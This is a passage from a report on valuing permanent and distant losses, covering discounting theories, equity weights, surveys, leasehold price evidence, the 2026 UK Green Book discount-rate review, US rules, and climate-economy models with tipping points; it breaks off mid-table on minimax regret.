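Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, presents a compromise in which neither the present nor the future may dictate how possible outcomes are ranked. An ordinary discounted total lets the present dictate, because what happens after some distant date can no longer change which of two outcomes ranks higher. A long-run average lets the future dictate, because it ignores any finite number of generations. Chichilnisky therefore adds to the discounted total a second term that depends only on wellbeing in the very long run.

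For example, suppose a protected fishery yields 1 a year forever, while overfishing yields 3 a year for 50 years and nothing afterwards. At a discount rate of 3%, protection is worth 33 and overfishing 77. The long-run yield is 1 with protection and 0 without it, so protection wins if the long-run term has a weight above 44. This term makes permanence count separately from the discounted yields, but the two conditions do not determine its weight. The term also ignores any loss that is eventually reversed, even if the fish take a million years to come back.

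Ord proposes using infinite numbers. If each generation has a wellbeing of 1, the running total is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ord treats this sequence of totals as an infinite number, ω. A future with 2 in every generation is worth 2ω, and if one generation loses a unit of wellbeing, ω becomes ω − 1. These numbers belong to the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite and infinitely small ones. Every gain or loss changes the total, but swapping a finite number of generations does not.

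The method has several drawbacks. If generations alternate between gains and losses of growing size, as in 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the running total swings between positive and negative forever. Whether such a future is good or bad depends on an arbitrary technical choice about which dates to count. Ord prefers to leave these cases undecided, which gives his ranking the same gaps as an older, simpler test that ranks one future above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The method is also sensitive to delay. If wellbeing rises by 1 each generation, starting the whole sequence one generation later makes the future worse by ω.

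The theory has a more serious problem when it is used to rank risks. If an orchid would give people £1 worth of pleasure a year for ever, its extinction costs ω pounds, which is more than the cost of any war whose effects eventually end. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the orchid would be worse than the war. Ord acknowledges that the theory is "fanatical" in this sense and suspects that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand of us. If the war also left a tiny permanent trace, its cost would be infinite too, so the ranking would depend on which traces never fade, which nobody can know.

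### Inequality between and within generations

With μ, which sets how fast extra money loses its value, at 1.25 as before, each person's equity weight follows from their income:

weight = (today's average income / the person's income)^1.25

| Person | Income compared with today's average | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor person today | 0.1 | 17.8 |
| Average person today | 1 | 1 |
| Person in a richer future | 2 | 0.42 |
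| Descendant of the poor person, income doubled | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| Descendant of the poor person, still as poor | 0.1 | 17.8 |

A pound for the poor person today is worth as much as £42 for the person in the richer future. A higher μ widens the gap. When μ is 2, the poor person's pound has a weight of 100 and the future person's has a weight of 0.25, so the £42 becomes £400. Concern about inequality can therefore count against spending on the distant future. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested on similar grounds that money for climate policy might do more good if governments spent it on poverty now.

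But the same weights favour descendants who stay poor. Rendall calls it an "ecological fallacy" to discount harm to these people because the average person will be richer. The fallacy can also involve averages across possible futures. Suppose there is a 99% chance that people will be twice as rich as today's average and a 1% chance that they will be only a tenth as rich. The weight at the average of these incomes is 0.43, but the average of the two weights is 0.59, almost 40% higher, because the poor future, though unlikely, gets a very large weight.

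Greaves applies this to climate policy. Rich people alive today would pay most of the cost of cutting emissions, and poor people, now and in the future, would get most of the benefit. The people who benefit may therefore be hardly richer than those who pay, even if the world economy keeps growing.

Equity weights have a large effect when inequity persists. Without them, a permanent loss of £1 a year has a present value of £200 for a group whose income never grows and £42 for people with average income growth. If the group's income is a tenth of the average, the equity weight raises the £200 to about £3,560, roughly 85 times the £42.

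This reasoning applies whether or not the inequity is reversible. If land reform would work just as well in five years, waiting would not make the inequity permanent, but each pound the group loses in the meantime still counts for almost 18. A harm that people could repair at any time may therefore deserve priority over an irreversible loss to people who are much better off. The weight depends on a forecast that the group will stay poor, and a successful reform would reduce the weight on the group's descendants.

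### Losses that nothing can replace

So far, this report has treated every loss as having a price, even if that price rises over time or varies with income. Spiekermann gives three reasons for avoiding some irreversible losses, and only the first, keeping options open under uncertainty, fits easily into a calculation based on prices. The other two are that people have reason to care about the survival of some goods beyond their own lives, and that we may have duties to future generations, though he thinks a theory of those duties is hard to work out.

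Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility concerns goods that a payment of equal value cannot replace, such as a species, a beach or a friendship. In an example he borrows from the political theorist Robert Goodin, people who valued a wild river for its origins and history would not accept an artificial watercourse as a substitute. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1987, when it observed that money can seldom make up for environmental injury, although it refused to presume that every such injury is irreparable.

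Economists have a related dispute about sustainability. Under weak sustainability, a generation may use up nature if it leaves behind something of at least equal value, such as schools, machines or savings. Under strong sustainability, it must also preserve nature itself, or at least the parts that nothing else can replace. In the earlier model of relative prices, the two sides disagree about σ, the ease of substitution.

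Weak sustainability also requires someone to provide the replacement. Parfit discusses a policy that might cause genetic deformities in later generations. Compensating a child born with a deformity in 20 years requires setting aside less money now than compensating one born next year, but this matters only if somebody pays the compensation. Likewise, a government might destroy a wetland because $52,000 invested now would cover the damage in a century. If it then spends the money on something else, it has compensated nobody.

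If we never traded irreplaceable things for anything else, we couldn't rank them. When a government can save either a crane species or a turtle species from extinction, a rule that forbids both losses doesn't help it choose. The rule would also require the government to spend everything it has on species before it built a hospital. Rendall describes the same problem for the view that everyone must have enough before anyone gets more. Since medicine can nearly always do a little more for the sickest people, society would keep paying until everyone else had barely enough as well.

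Sunstein avoids this by denying that irreplaceable goods are infinitely valuable. We make sacrifices for friends, but not unlimited ones, and we treat endangered species the same way. The drawback is that his second conception offers no rule for ranking, as he acknowledges.

Losses of the same kind can be ranked without a common price, however. Losing the last population of cranes is worse than losing one of twenty populations, and losing a whole family of languages is worse than losing one dialect. To compare the cranes with the languages, or either with a war, someone still has to judge how much each is worth.

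### People who would not otherwise exist

A duty to future generations seems to require that our choices could make them worse off. Suppose a country must decide whether to use up its fisheries quickly or slowly. The decision affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, it may be that nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. If the country used up the fish quickly and the people alive then have lives worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, since they would otherwise not exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

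The problem is most serious for lasting harms. Most of the people who would suffer from 20 years of river pollution are already alive, but almost everyone who would miss an extinct species has yet to be born. Lloyd mentions that Duncan Purves defends discounting on the grounds that the further away people are in time, the more likely they are to owe their existence to the policy in question, and so to have some reason to be glad of it. If only harm to particular people counted, the result would be something like ignoring harms more than a century or two away.

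A common reply is to compare outcomes instead of people. On this view, a future is worse if the people in it are worse off than the different people who would otherwise have lived. Economists who add up wellbeing across generations already make this comparison, though it becomes controversial when a policy also changes how many people are born.

Others appeal to rights. We may wrong our successors if we leave them without safe water or basic security, even if they owe us their existence. This argument works well for a ruined climate or a permanent state of war, but less well for the loss of an orchid, which leaves nobody below a decent minimum. For the orchid, it may be better to rely on Spiekermann's point that people can have reason to preserve something beyond their own lives, since that reason does not require a victim.

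We also don't know what future people will want. Quasi-option value covers the ordinary uncertainty about this, but what we leave behind also shapes what people want. Children who might have learned to love a wetland may not miss it if they grow up beside a car park instead. If we measured the loss by the preferences of those who live with it, destroying the wetland would seem less harmful the more completely people forgot it.

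It seems safer to give priority to things that future people will need whatever else they want, such as health, clean water, peace and schooling, and to leave them enough variety to form their own tastes. Schooling is an especially clear case, because people whose families have gone without it for generations may not ask for it even if they are worse off without it.

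## Surveys, market prices and government rules on discount rates

Moral argument has not produced an agreed discount rate, but a finance ministry that compares a flood barrier with a hospital still has to choose one. Officials can consult expert recommendations, the prices of assets that last for centuries, and the rates other governments use. Depending on the source, the present value of a £1 million loss in 100 years ranges from about £1,000 to more than £300,000.

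### What experts recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2018) asked people who had published on discounting in economics journals what discount rate, after inflation, a government should apply to risk-free effects more than a century away. The more than 200 experts who replied recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, and over three quarters of them found 2% acceptable.

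The experts agreed much less about the reasons for their rates. Their average answers for the parts of the Ramsey rule were about 1.1% for pure time preference, 1.35 for μ and 1.7% for growth. These give a rate of 3.4%, more than a percentage point above the average rate they recommended. Most of them evidently did not get their rate from the simple Ramsey rule.

An expert's reasons for recommending a discount rate matter when a harm falls on people who stay poor. Suppose two experts both recommend 2%, with μ at 1. One assumes growth of 2% and no pure time preference, and the other assumes growth of 0.5% and pure time preference of 1.5%. For a group whose income never grows, the first expert's rate falls to zero and the second's to 1.5%. At those rates, a loss of £1 million to that group in 100 years has a present value of £1 million for the first expert and £226,000 for the second.

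Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2023) put similar questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The median philosopher also recommended 2%. Many philosophers reject pure time preference, but growth alone can justify that figure, as the first expert above shows. The sample of philosophers was much smaller than that of economists, and philosophers who think discounting is a mistake may have been less willing to name a rate.

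Freeman and Groom, who worked on both surveys, ran another for their 2026 review of the UK discount rate. This time they surveyed a wide range of stakeholders and also consulted panels of academics and groups of officials who use the government's guidance. They report that most respondents wanted the rate to reflect how society values the future rather than what private investors earn. Respondents strongly favoured lower rates for more distant effects, and many expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

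Stakeholders are not a random sample, and some of them want the government to fund long-term projects. One submission to the review, CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, came from a research centre that works on the transition to a low-carbon economy. It agreed with most survey respondents on how to set the rate. The survey is good evidence of what informed people in Britain would accept, but it adds less to the two earlier surveys than it seems to, because the same researchers designed all three and some experts may have answered more than one.

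### What the public says about present and future lives

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked about 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save lives now and ones that would save more lives later. The median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply a discount rate of about 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% a year over 100 years.

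Taken literally, the answers mean that a death in 2126 matters about a fortieth as much as a death now. But many people who always chose the present programme said that society would find other ways to save lives in the future. They were predicting that the later deaths would be easier to prevent. People choosing which of Lloyd's two missiles to stop may be making the same prediction.

In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), Shane Frederick tested how much the result depends on the wording of the question. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most said the two were equally bad. People therefore seem to discount future lives heavily or not at all, depending on the wording. Frederick's question comes closer to measuring pure time preference because it states that the later person dies, so respondents can't assume that a cure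 will arrive first.

### Leaseholds and freeholds

Housing prices show what people actually paid, unlike survey answers about what they would do. In England and Singapore, a buyer can own a home for good, as a freehold, or for a fixed number of years, as a leasehold. If a freehold flat costs £500,000 and an identical flat with a 100-year lease costs £450,000, the £50,000 difference is the price of owning the flat from 2126 onwards.

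Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015) used this comparison in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*. They collected sales records from both countries and adjusted for differences in size, location and quality. Leases of about 100 years sold for more than 10% less than freeholds. If buyers discount at r and expect rents to grow at g, the gap for a lease of T years should be

gap = e^(−(r − g)T)

With rents growing at about 0.7% a year after inflation, the prices implied a discount rate of at most 2.6% for income more than a century away. If buyers had used 6%, which is closer to the usual return on housing, the gap on the £500,000 flat would have been only about £2,500.

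Leaseholds could also sell for less than freeholds because leaseholders pay ground rent or need permission to alter their homes. Giglio and colleagues checked this with leases of more than 700 years, which carry similar restrictions, and found that they sold for about the same price as freeholds. This makes restrictions an unlikely explanation. Buyers also paid nothing extra for permanence once a lease was long enough, as the present-value formula predicts.

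Another difficulty is that many English leaseholders have had a legal right since 1993 to extend their lease or buy the freehold, so the price of a lease partly reflects the cost of an extension. Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt (2018) avoided this problem in *The Time Value of Housing* by using London sales from 1987 to 1992. They too found discount rates that fall as the horizon lengthens, which supports the original result.

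The level of the rate is less stable. *Dynamics of the Long-Run Housing Yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2024) compares flats whose leases had just been extended with similar flats whose leases had not, and finds that the long-run return buyers expected from housing fell sharply between the early 2000s and the early 2020s. A government that set its discount rate by the market would have had to raise the weight it gave to the 22nd century several times in those years, although nothing had changed about the people who will live then.

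Housing is also a risky investment, and its discount rate may not suit projects that protect against disaster. Giglio, Maggiori, Rao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* that 2.6% is an upper limit on the discount rate for climate measures that pay off when the economy is doing badly.

### Why a buyer's price may not show what later generations are owed

Someone who buys a 100-year lease will not be alive when it ends, but they care about its length because it affects what the next buyer will pay. The next buyer cares for the same reason. Buyers can therefore put a high price on the distant future even if none of them cares about anyone living in 2126. A low price would not show that those future people matter less, either, because they cannot bid, and prices depend on the incomes and plans of people who can afford property now.

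Market rates show what else a government could do with its money. If it can safely earn 2.6% after inflation, about £77,000 invested today grows to £1 million in a century, enough to compensate the victims of a £1 million loss at that time. This reasoning holds only if someone actually pays the compensation and money can make up for the loss. The leasehold evidence is therefore more useful for valuing damage to a sea wall than the extinction of a crane species, and it is of little use for valuing losses to a group that nobody intends to compensate.

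### The UK review of 2026

The Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending, had used a standard discount rate of 3.5% since 2003, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. In their review dated 30 June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended 3%, made up of 2% for the passage of time and 1% for risk.

Freeman and Groom began with the Ramsey rule. The old guidance assumed that consumption per person would grow by 2% a year, the average from 1949 to 1999. They reduced this to 1.5%, raised μ from 1 to 1.25 and kept pure time preference at 0.5%. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the chance of a rare economic disaster, because people who fear a severe slump value safe savings more. The result was 1.875%. They settled on 2% because inflation-protected government bonds were yielding about 2% in June 2026, and their survey and other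 countries' guidance pointed to a similar figure.

This agreement is reassuring but weaker than it looks. Freeman and Groom also give a plausible range for each number in the formula. The lowest values give a rate of 0%, and the highest give 3.1%. A loss of £1 million in 100 years is worth £1 million today at the first rate and about £46,000 at the second. Bond yields can narrow this range only for the next few decades, since the longest yield Freeman and Groom report is for 40 years.

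The 1% for risk is there because most public projects bring larger benefits when the economy is doing well. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom, when an extra pound matters less. Under the Arrow–Lind theorem, a government can ignore such risk because it spreads the risk over so many taxpayers. Freeman and Groom think the evidence no longer supports this. Estimates based on consumption justified adding about 0.5%, and those based on financial markets 1.9%. Freeman and Groom chose 1%, which was also close to what their survey respondents suggested.

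For projects that insure society against severe shocks, they recommend subtracting 0.5% instead, which gives a rate of 1.5%. Their examples include preparations for pandemics and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. A department would need the Treasury's consent to use the lower rate. All the rates fall with time, mainly because nobody knows what growth will be in the long run:

| Years from now | Standard projects | Social insurance projects |
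| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–30 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| After 125 | Explicit welfare analysis | Explicit welfare analysis |

Each rate applies only to the years in its own row. An analyst valuing a £1 million loss in year 100 therefore discounts it at 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for the next 45 and 2.25% for the last 25, which gives a present value of about £78,000. If the project counts as social insurance, the present value is £339,000, more than four times as much.

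The table stops at 125 years because the effect of a small error in the rate grows with the horizon. Using 2% instead of 2.5% raises the present value of a loss by 16% if it occurs in 30 years, but by 166% if it occurs in 200 years. Freeman and Groom want a full analysis of wellbeing instead for such distant effects and for projects that could change the growth of the whole economy, particularly for nuclear decommissioning. This is sensible, but it leaves officials without a standard figure for the centuries in which a permanent harm differs from a long-lasting one.

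Under the old guidance, analysts were to test very long-term projects with pure time preference at zero as well as 0.5%. Freeman and Groom would drop this test because they think a present value should be the Treasury's single best estimate. For projects that affect several generations, they would instead add a table of undiscounted costs and benefits in each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. If a waste store will cost £10 million a year to guard until 2326, the table would show that burden in full, whereas the present value would reflect very little of it. But the review includes no rule for weighing the table against the present value, and busy ministers may look only at the latter.

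### What the Treasury adopted

The Treasury announced on 4 September 2026 that it would cut the standard discount rate to 3%. According to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), it wanted to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". On 28 October, the day of the Budget, the Treasury added the new approach to discounting to its guidance, *The Green Book* (2013), now in a 2026 edition.

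The University of York (2026), where Freeman is a professor, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also agreed to review the rate every five years. The cut to 3% alone adds little to the present value of losses in the distant future. If the Treasury changed only the rate for the first 30 years and kept the old rates of 3% and 2.5% for later periods, a loss of £1 million in year 100 would be valued at £59,000 today, compared with £51,000 under the old rules and £78,000 under the full schedule that Freeman and Groom proposed.

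A lower rate also raises the value of anything else that lasts. Cutting the rate from 3.5% to 3% raises the value of a reservoir that would supply water for a century, and also the value of preserving the valley it would flood. The change favours long-lived projects over short-lived ones, but it does not consistently favour preservation over development.

A new discount rate can also change the reported cost of a decision without changing what anyone pays. In September 2026 an opposition MP asked how the new rate would affect the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments were still expected to average £101 million a year in today's money and that only the calculation of their present value had changed. If the payments were equal every year, their present value would rise from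 about £2.9 billion under the old rates to £3.3 billion under the review's schedule.

### The United States since 2023

From 2003, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to assess regulations using discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate was based on the return on government bonds, and the 7% rate on the average return on private capital before tax. In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB replaced both with a central rate of 2%, based on more recent bond yields, and allowed slightly lower rates for the distant future.

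The new guidance lasted little more than a year. In an executive order of 31 January 2025, President Trump told the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, with its discount rates of 3% and 7%. In May 2025 the office told agencies to put a monetary value on the damage from greenhouse gases only when the law required it, and then to do only the minimum required. When an agency doesn't value that damage, the discount rate has no effect on how the damage counts in its analysis.

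In 2026 the US government was still using different discount rates for different purposes. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) set 3.25% for federal water projects in fiscal year 2026. The budget office publishes another set of rates every year, based on interest rate forecasts. For 2026 these ran from 3.4% over three years to 4.1% over 30 years, before subtracting inflation (OMB, 2026). Agencies use them for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) states that they do not apply to regulations or to the costs and benefits of public investment, so they did not replace the 3% and 7% rates.

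### A loss of 1 million in 100 years

| Source of the rate | Rate | Present value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK rules before October 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 51,000 |
| UK review, standard projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | 78,000 |
| UK review, social insurance | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 339,000 |
| Median expert; US central rate of 2023 | 2% | 138,000 |
| US rules of 2003, reinstated in 2025: lower rate | 3% | 52,000 |
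| US rules of 2003, reinstated in 2025: higher rate | 7% | 1,150 |
| US federal water projects, 2026 | 3.25% | 41,000 |
| Leaseholds in England and Singapore | 2.6% | 77,000 |

The changes in the US discount rate also affect how much weight a harm's permanence gets. Damage after year 100 makes up about 14% of the present value of a permanent harm at a 2% rate, 5% at 3% and 0.1% at 7%.

The price assigned to a future loss can matter as much as the discount rate. Freeman and Groom recommend that officials assume, unless they have better evidence, that the value of what ecosystems provide rises as fast as incomes. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, a service worth £1 million today would be worth £4.4 million in 100 years, and the present value of losing it in that year would rise from £78,000 to about £345,000. Cutting the discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, even with all the later reductions, only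 raised the figure from £51,000 to £78,000.

They do not think any discount rate can deal with irreversibility itself. For extinction and lock-in, they recommend methods that put a value on keeping options open, such as the calculation for the wetland. For things that nothing can replace, they suggest the government set a price from its own targets, as it already does for carbon. If the law required wildlife to recover by a certain date, a developer's project would be charged the cost of restoring as much wildlife elsewhere as it destroyed. This works for common habitats, but the last colony of a species cannot be restored elsewhere, so no such price exists and ministers would have to decide whether to forbid the project.

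## Climate-economy simulations with lasting damage

A discount rate converts future damage into a present value, but economists first have to estimate how large the damage will be and how long it will last. For climate change, they do this with climate-economy models, also called integrated assessment models. Governments have used these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Estimates range from about $10 to several thousand dollars, and much of the difference comes from assumptions about whether the damage lasts.

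### From a tonne of gas to a present value

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, built a model that follows the usual steps. It starts from a scenario for emissions, population and economic growth. It converts the emissions into concentrations of gases in the air, and those into warming and sea-level rise. Damage functions, which relate climate change to economic losses, then reduce each country's income. The model translates the lost consumption into lost wellbeing and discounts it. They ran the model with and without an extra pulse of emissions in 2020. The difference in wellbeing per extra tonne, converted into money, is the social cost of carbon.

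Permanence can enter this calculation at several points. Carbon dioxide is long-lived, so the warming lasts for decades or longer after emissions stop, unless people remove the gas from the air. Methane has an atmospheric lifetime of only 12.4 years. Suppose each gas caused $1 of damage in the first year, and the damage from methane faded as the gas disappeared while that from carbon dioxide never faded. At a discount rate of 3%, the present value of the damage would be about $9 for methane and $33 for carbon dioxide. In reality, a tonne of methane does far more damage at first than a tonne of carbon dioxide. Warming may also push part of the climate past a tipping point, or reduce economic growth, so that the loss becomes larger every year.

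### Damage to output and damage to growth

Suppose a single hot year cuts output by 1%. If the economy recovers completely the next year, the loss is 1% of one year's output. If output instead stays 1% below its old level permanently, the loss is 33% of a year's output, assuming a 3% discount rate and no underlying growth.

Global warming makes every year hotter, which widens the difference. The table gives the present value of the loss as a share of one year's output:

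| After a hot year | One hot year | Every year hot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output recovers fully the next year | 1% | 33% |
| Output makes up a tenth of the remaining loss each year | 8% | 250% |
| Output never recovers | 33% | 860% |

Economists call the damage in the top row "level damage" and the damage in the bottom row "growth damage". With growth damage, each hot year takes away another 1% of output, so the economy shrinks for ever and the total loss is worth more than eight years' output. Even a permanent cut of 0.1 percentage points in the growth rate would cost 111% of a year's output. These figures hold the discount rate at 3%, but a shrinking economy would justify a lower rate, which would make the loss even larger.

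Real climate damage probably includes several kinds of cost. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) distinguishes costs that continue as long as the climate stays hot, such as extra cooling, from costs that arise once during the change, such as moving a business away from a rising sea. Fast warming costs more than slow warming because people have to abandon buildings and equipment before they wear out. If a country then rebuilds with money it would have spent on new factories or schools, its economic growth may also slow.

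Dietz and colleagues gave level damage and growth damage equal weight in their main estimate because the evidence was too tentative to choose between them. Without tipping points, the resulting social cost of carbon was $52 a tonne. When they assumed pure growth damage instead, it rose to thousands of dollars, with the same emissions and discounting assumptions.

### Tipping points and the social cost of carbon

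Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, added an irreversible tipping point to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. Crossing a certain temperature permanently makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide, or else permanently weakens the oceans and forests that absorb the gas. The planner does not know the temperature. Every value between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit, 4.27°C of warming in the main case, is equally likely to be the threshold. If warming rises from T to T′, the chance of crossing it is

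(T′ − T) / (4.27 − T)

If the world has warmed by 1°C without crossing the tipping threshold, another 0.1°C has a 3% chance of crossing it. At 3°C, with the threshold still uncrossed, the chance rises to 8% because the range of temperatures where the threshold could lie is narrower.

Under the strongest versions of these tipping points, the optimal carbon tax in 2015 rose from about $10 a tonne to about $14, and peak warming fell by up to 0.5°C. This is a modest response to an irreversible change, probably partly because of discounting. DICE then had a pure time preference of 1.5% and a μ of 2. With growth of 1.5%, the discount rate is 4.5%, so damage a century from now counts for only about 1% of its full value. Lemoine and Traeger found in *Watch Your Step* (2014) that the tax increase also grows over time.

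The effect is larger when one tipping point can make another more likely. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) included three such tipping points, which nearly doubled today's optimal tax and increased the cost of delaying the optimal policy until mid-century by nearly 150%. The cost of delay is the more useful number for a government deciding when to act.

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek reached a much higher figure in 2016, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*. They modelled the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, a more persistent El Niño, and a reorganisation of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north. Each event gradually and irreversibly lowers world output, eventually by 5% to 15%. Including these events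 raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 and the optimal immediate cut in emissions from 18% to 56%.

Yet the expected damage from these events was only 0.53% of world output in 2100 and 1.89% in 2200. Such small and distant losses have a large effect on the social cost of carbon mainly because Cai and colleagues changed how the model discounts. They replaced DICE's μ of 1.45 with the equivalent of about 0.67 for comparisons between periods, and set risk aversion separately. With growth of 1.5%, this lowers the growth component of the discount rate from 2.2% to 1%. Under DICE's own preferences, the tipping points raise the social cost of carbon only from $15 to $28. The lower μ raises it to $104, and higher risk aversion brings it to $116.

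In these simulations, passing a tipping point generally lowers the social cost of carbon, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent that event. Losing the Greenland ice sheet instead makes the social cost of carbon jump, because it makes a reorganisation of the Atlantic circulation more likely. If the circulation then reorganises too, the social cost of carbon falls sharply. In this model, an irreversible loss that has already happened is a reason for further emission cuts only if it makes another loss more likely.

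Dietz and colleagues combined eight tipping points from earlier studies and found a much smaller effect, an increase of about 25% in the social cost of carbon, to $65. Methane from the seabed and carbon from thawing permafrost accounted for most of the increase. The dieback of the Amazon added only 0.1%, because the model includes the carbon that a dying forest releases but puts no price on its species or its other benefits. A major ecosystem change may have almost no effect on the social cost of carbon because nobody has valued most of what would disappear.

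The studies use dollars of different years, so the percentages are easier to compare than the prices:

| Tipping points | Pure time preference | μ | Cost per tonne without tipping | Cost per tonne with tipping | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, at an unknown temperature | 1.5% | 2 | $10 | up to $14 | up to about 40% |
| Five, with DICE's preferences | 1.5% | 1.45 | $15 | $28 | about 90% |
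| Five, with new preferences | 1.5% | 0.67 | $36 | $116 | about 220% |
| Eight, from earlier studies | 1% | 1.5 | $52 | $65 | about 25% |

When Dietz and colleagues varied all their uncertain assumptions together, tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by 43% on average, but at least doubled it in about a tenth of the runs.

Keen, Lenton and colleagues criticized these results in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled* (2022). Lenton had also worked on the study with the $116 estimate. The critics found it inconceivable that tipping points would lower world consumption by only 1.4% at 6°C of warming, a temperature the Earth last experienced about 40 million years ago. Dietz, Rising and colleagues responded in *Reply to Keen et al* (2022) that the 1.4% comes on top of the much larger damage from warming itself, but agreed that 1.4%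 was probably an underestimate.

Another criticism is harder to answer. In the model, a slower Atlantic circulation slightly lowers the social cost of carbon because it cools some countries that would otherwise suffer from the heat. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that they left out its effects on rainfall, winds and marine life, and the apparent benefit may be due only to those omissions.

None of these simulations can establish how likely a tipping point is. Lemoine and Traeger assumed that every temperature in a range was equally likely to be the threshold, Cai and colleagues relied on expert judgement, and Dietz and colleagues took most of their assumptions from earlier models. The simulations are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. When Cai and colleagues varied the speed and size of the damage, the social cost of carbon ranged from $50 to $166. They call the size of the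 damage the most debatable part of their model.

### Evidence on whether warming lowers growth

Whether warming causes level damage or growth damage is partly a statistical question. Economists can compare a country's output in hotter and cooler years and check whether output recovers after a hot year. But weather records mostly contain temporary hot spells, while climate forecasts concern lasting warming. Wars, recessions and policy changes also make a hot year's effect harder to isolate the longer researchers track it.

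In an influential 2015 estimate, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel found that economic productivity peaks at an average temperature of around 13°C. They applied the effect of warming to growth, so losses accumulate. Extrapolating this effect over several centuries gives absurd results for cold countries. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, found that warming could make Mongolia, Iceland and Finland thousands of times richer by 2300 than they would otherwise be, so they capped the gains at 500%. The extrapolation fails because it assumes that a growth effect estimated from a few decades of data continues for centuries.

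In their 2024 working paper *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, Nath, Ramey and Klenow find that a temperature shock lowers output for years but does not lower growth permanently. Technology spreads between countries, which keeps their growth rates from permanently diverging. The resulting losses are several times larger than with pure level damage but well below those with permanent growth damage, much like those in the middle row of the earlier table.

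Bilal and Känzig, also in 2024, argued that studies of individual countries miss much of the damage, because global temperature is more closely linked to extreme weather than a single country's temperature is. They estimated that 1°C of global warming lowers world output by about 12%, which implies a social cost of carbon of more than $1,000 per ton. If they are right, the damage could be enormous even without a permanent fall in growth. But their method has fewer independent observations than one that compares countries, because there is only one global temperature record.

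### The retraction of a study in *Nature*

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that tried to measure how long the effects of climate on economic growth last. They used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions and projected that world income in 2049 would be 19% lower than it would be without climate change.

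Part of this result came from an error in the data for Uzbekistan. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the figures for 1995 to 1999 were converted at the wrong exchange rate, which created a large false jump in 2000. When Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang (a co-author of the 2015 estimate) removed Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the projected loss by 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, as The Daily Climate reported.

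In a separate critique, Christof Schötz argued that the study had treated neighbouring regions too much like independent observations. A drought or recession that hits ten regions at once is closer to one observation than to ten. He calculated that the results were not statistically significant after properly correcting for this.

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly accepted both criticisms and revised their analysis. Their central estimate for mid-century fell only to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too substantial for a correction, according to the notice reproduced in Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*. They planned to submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still did not account for strong correlations between distant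 regions in the same economic zone.

The retraction removes one of the few direct attempts to measure how long the damage lasts, but it does not show that warming causes only level damage. It also shows how much a long-run projection can depend on one country's accounts. The retraction had practical consequences because an international network of central banks and financial supervisors had based its updated climate scenarios on the paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends using a pool of damage estimates instead of a single study. This still leaves open how to choose a policy when the estimates differ so widely.

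### Policies that do well across many models

Rennels and colleagues used minimax regret rather than choosing the policy that does best on average across the models. A policy's regret in a model is how much worse it does there than the best policy for that model. Under this rule, a government chooses the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

Suppose four models predict mild damage and one predicts severe damage. The costs below include both damage and emission cuts.

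| Policy | Cost in each mild model | Cost in the severe model | Average cost | Largest regret |
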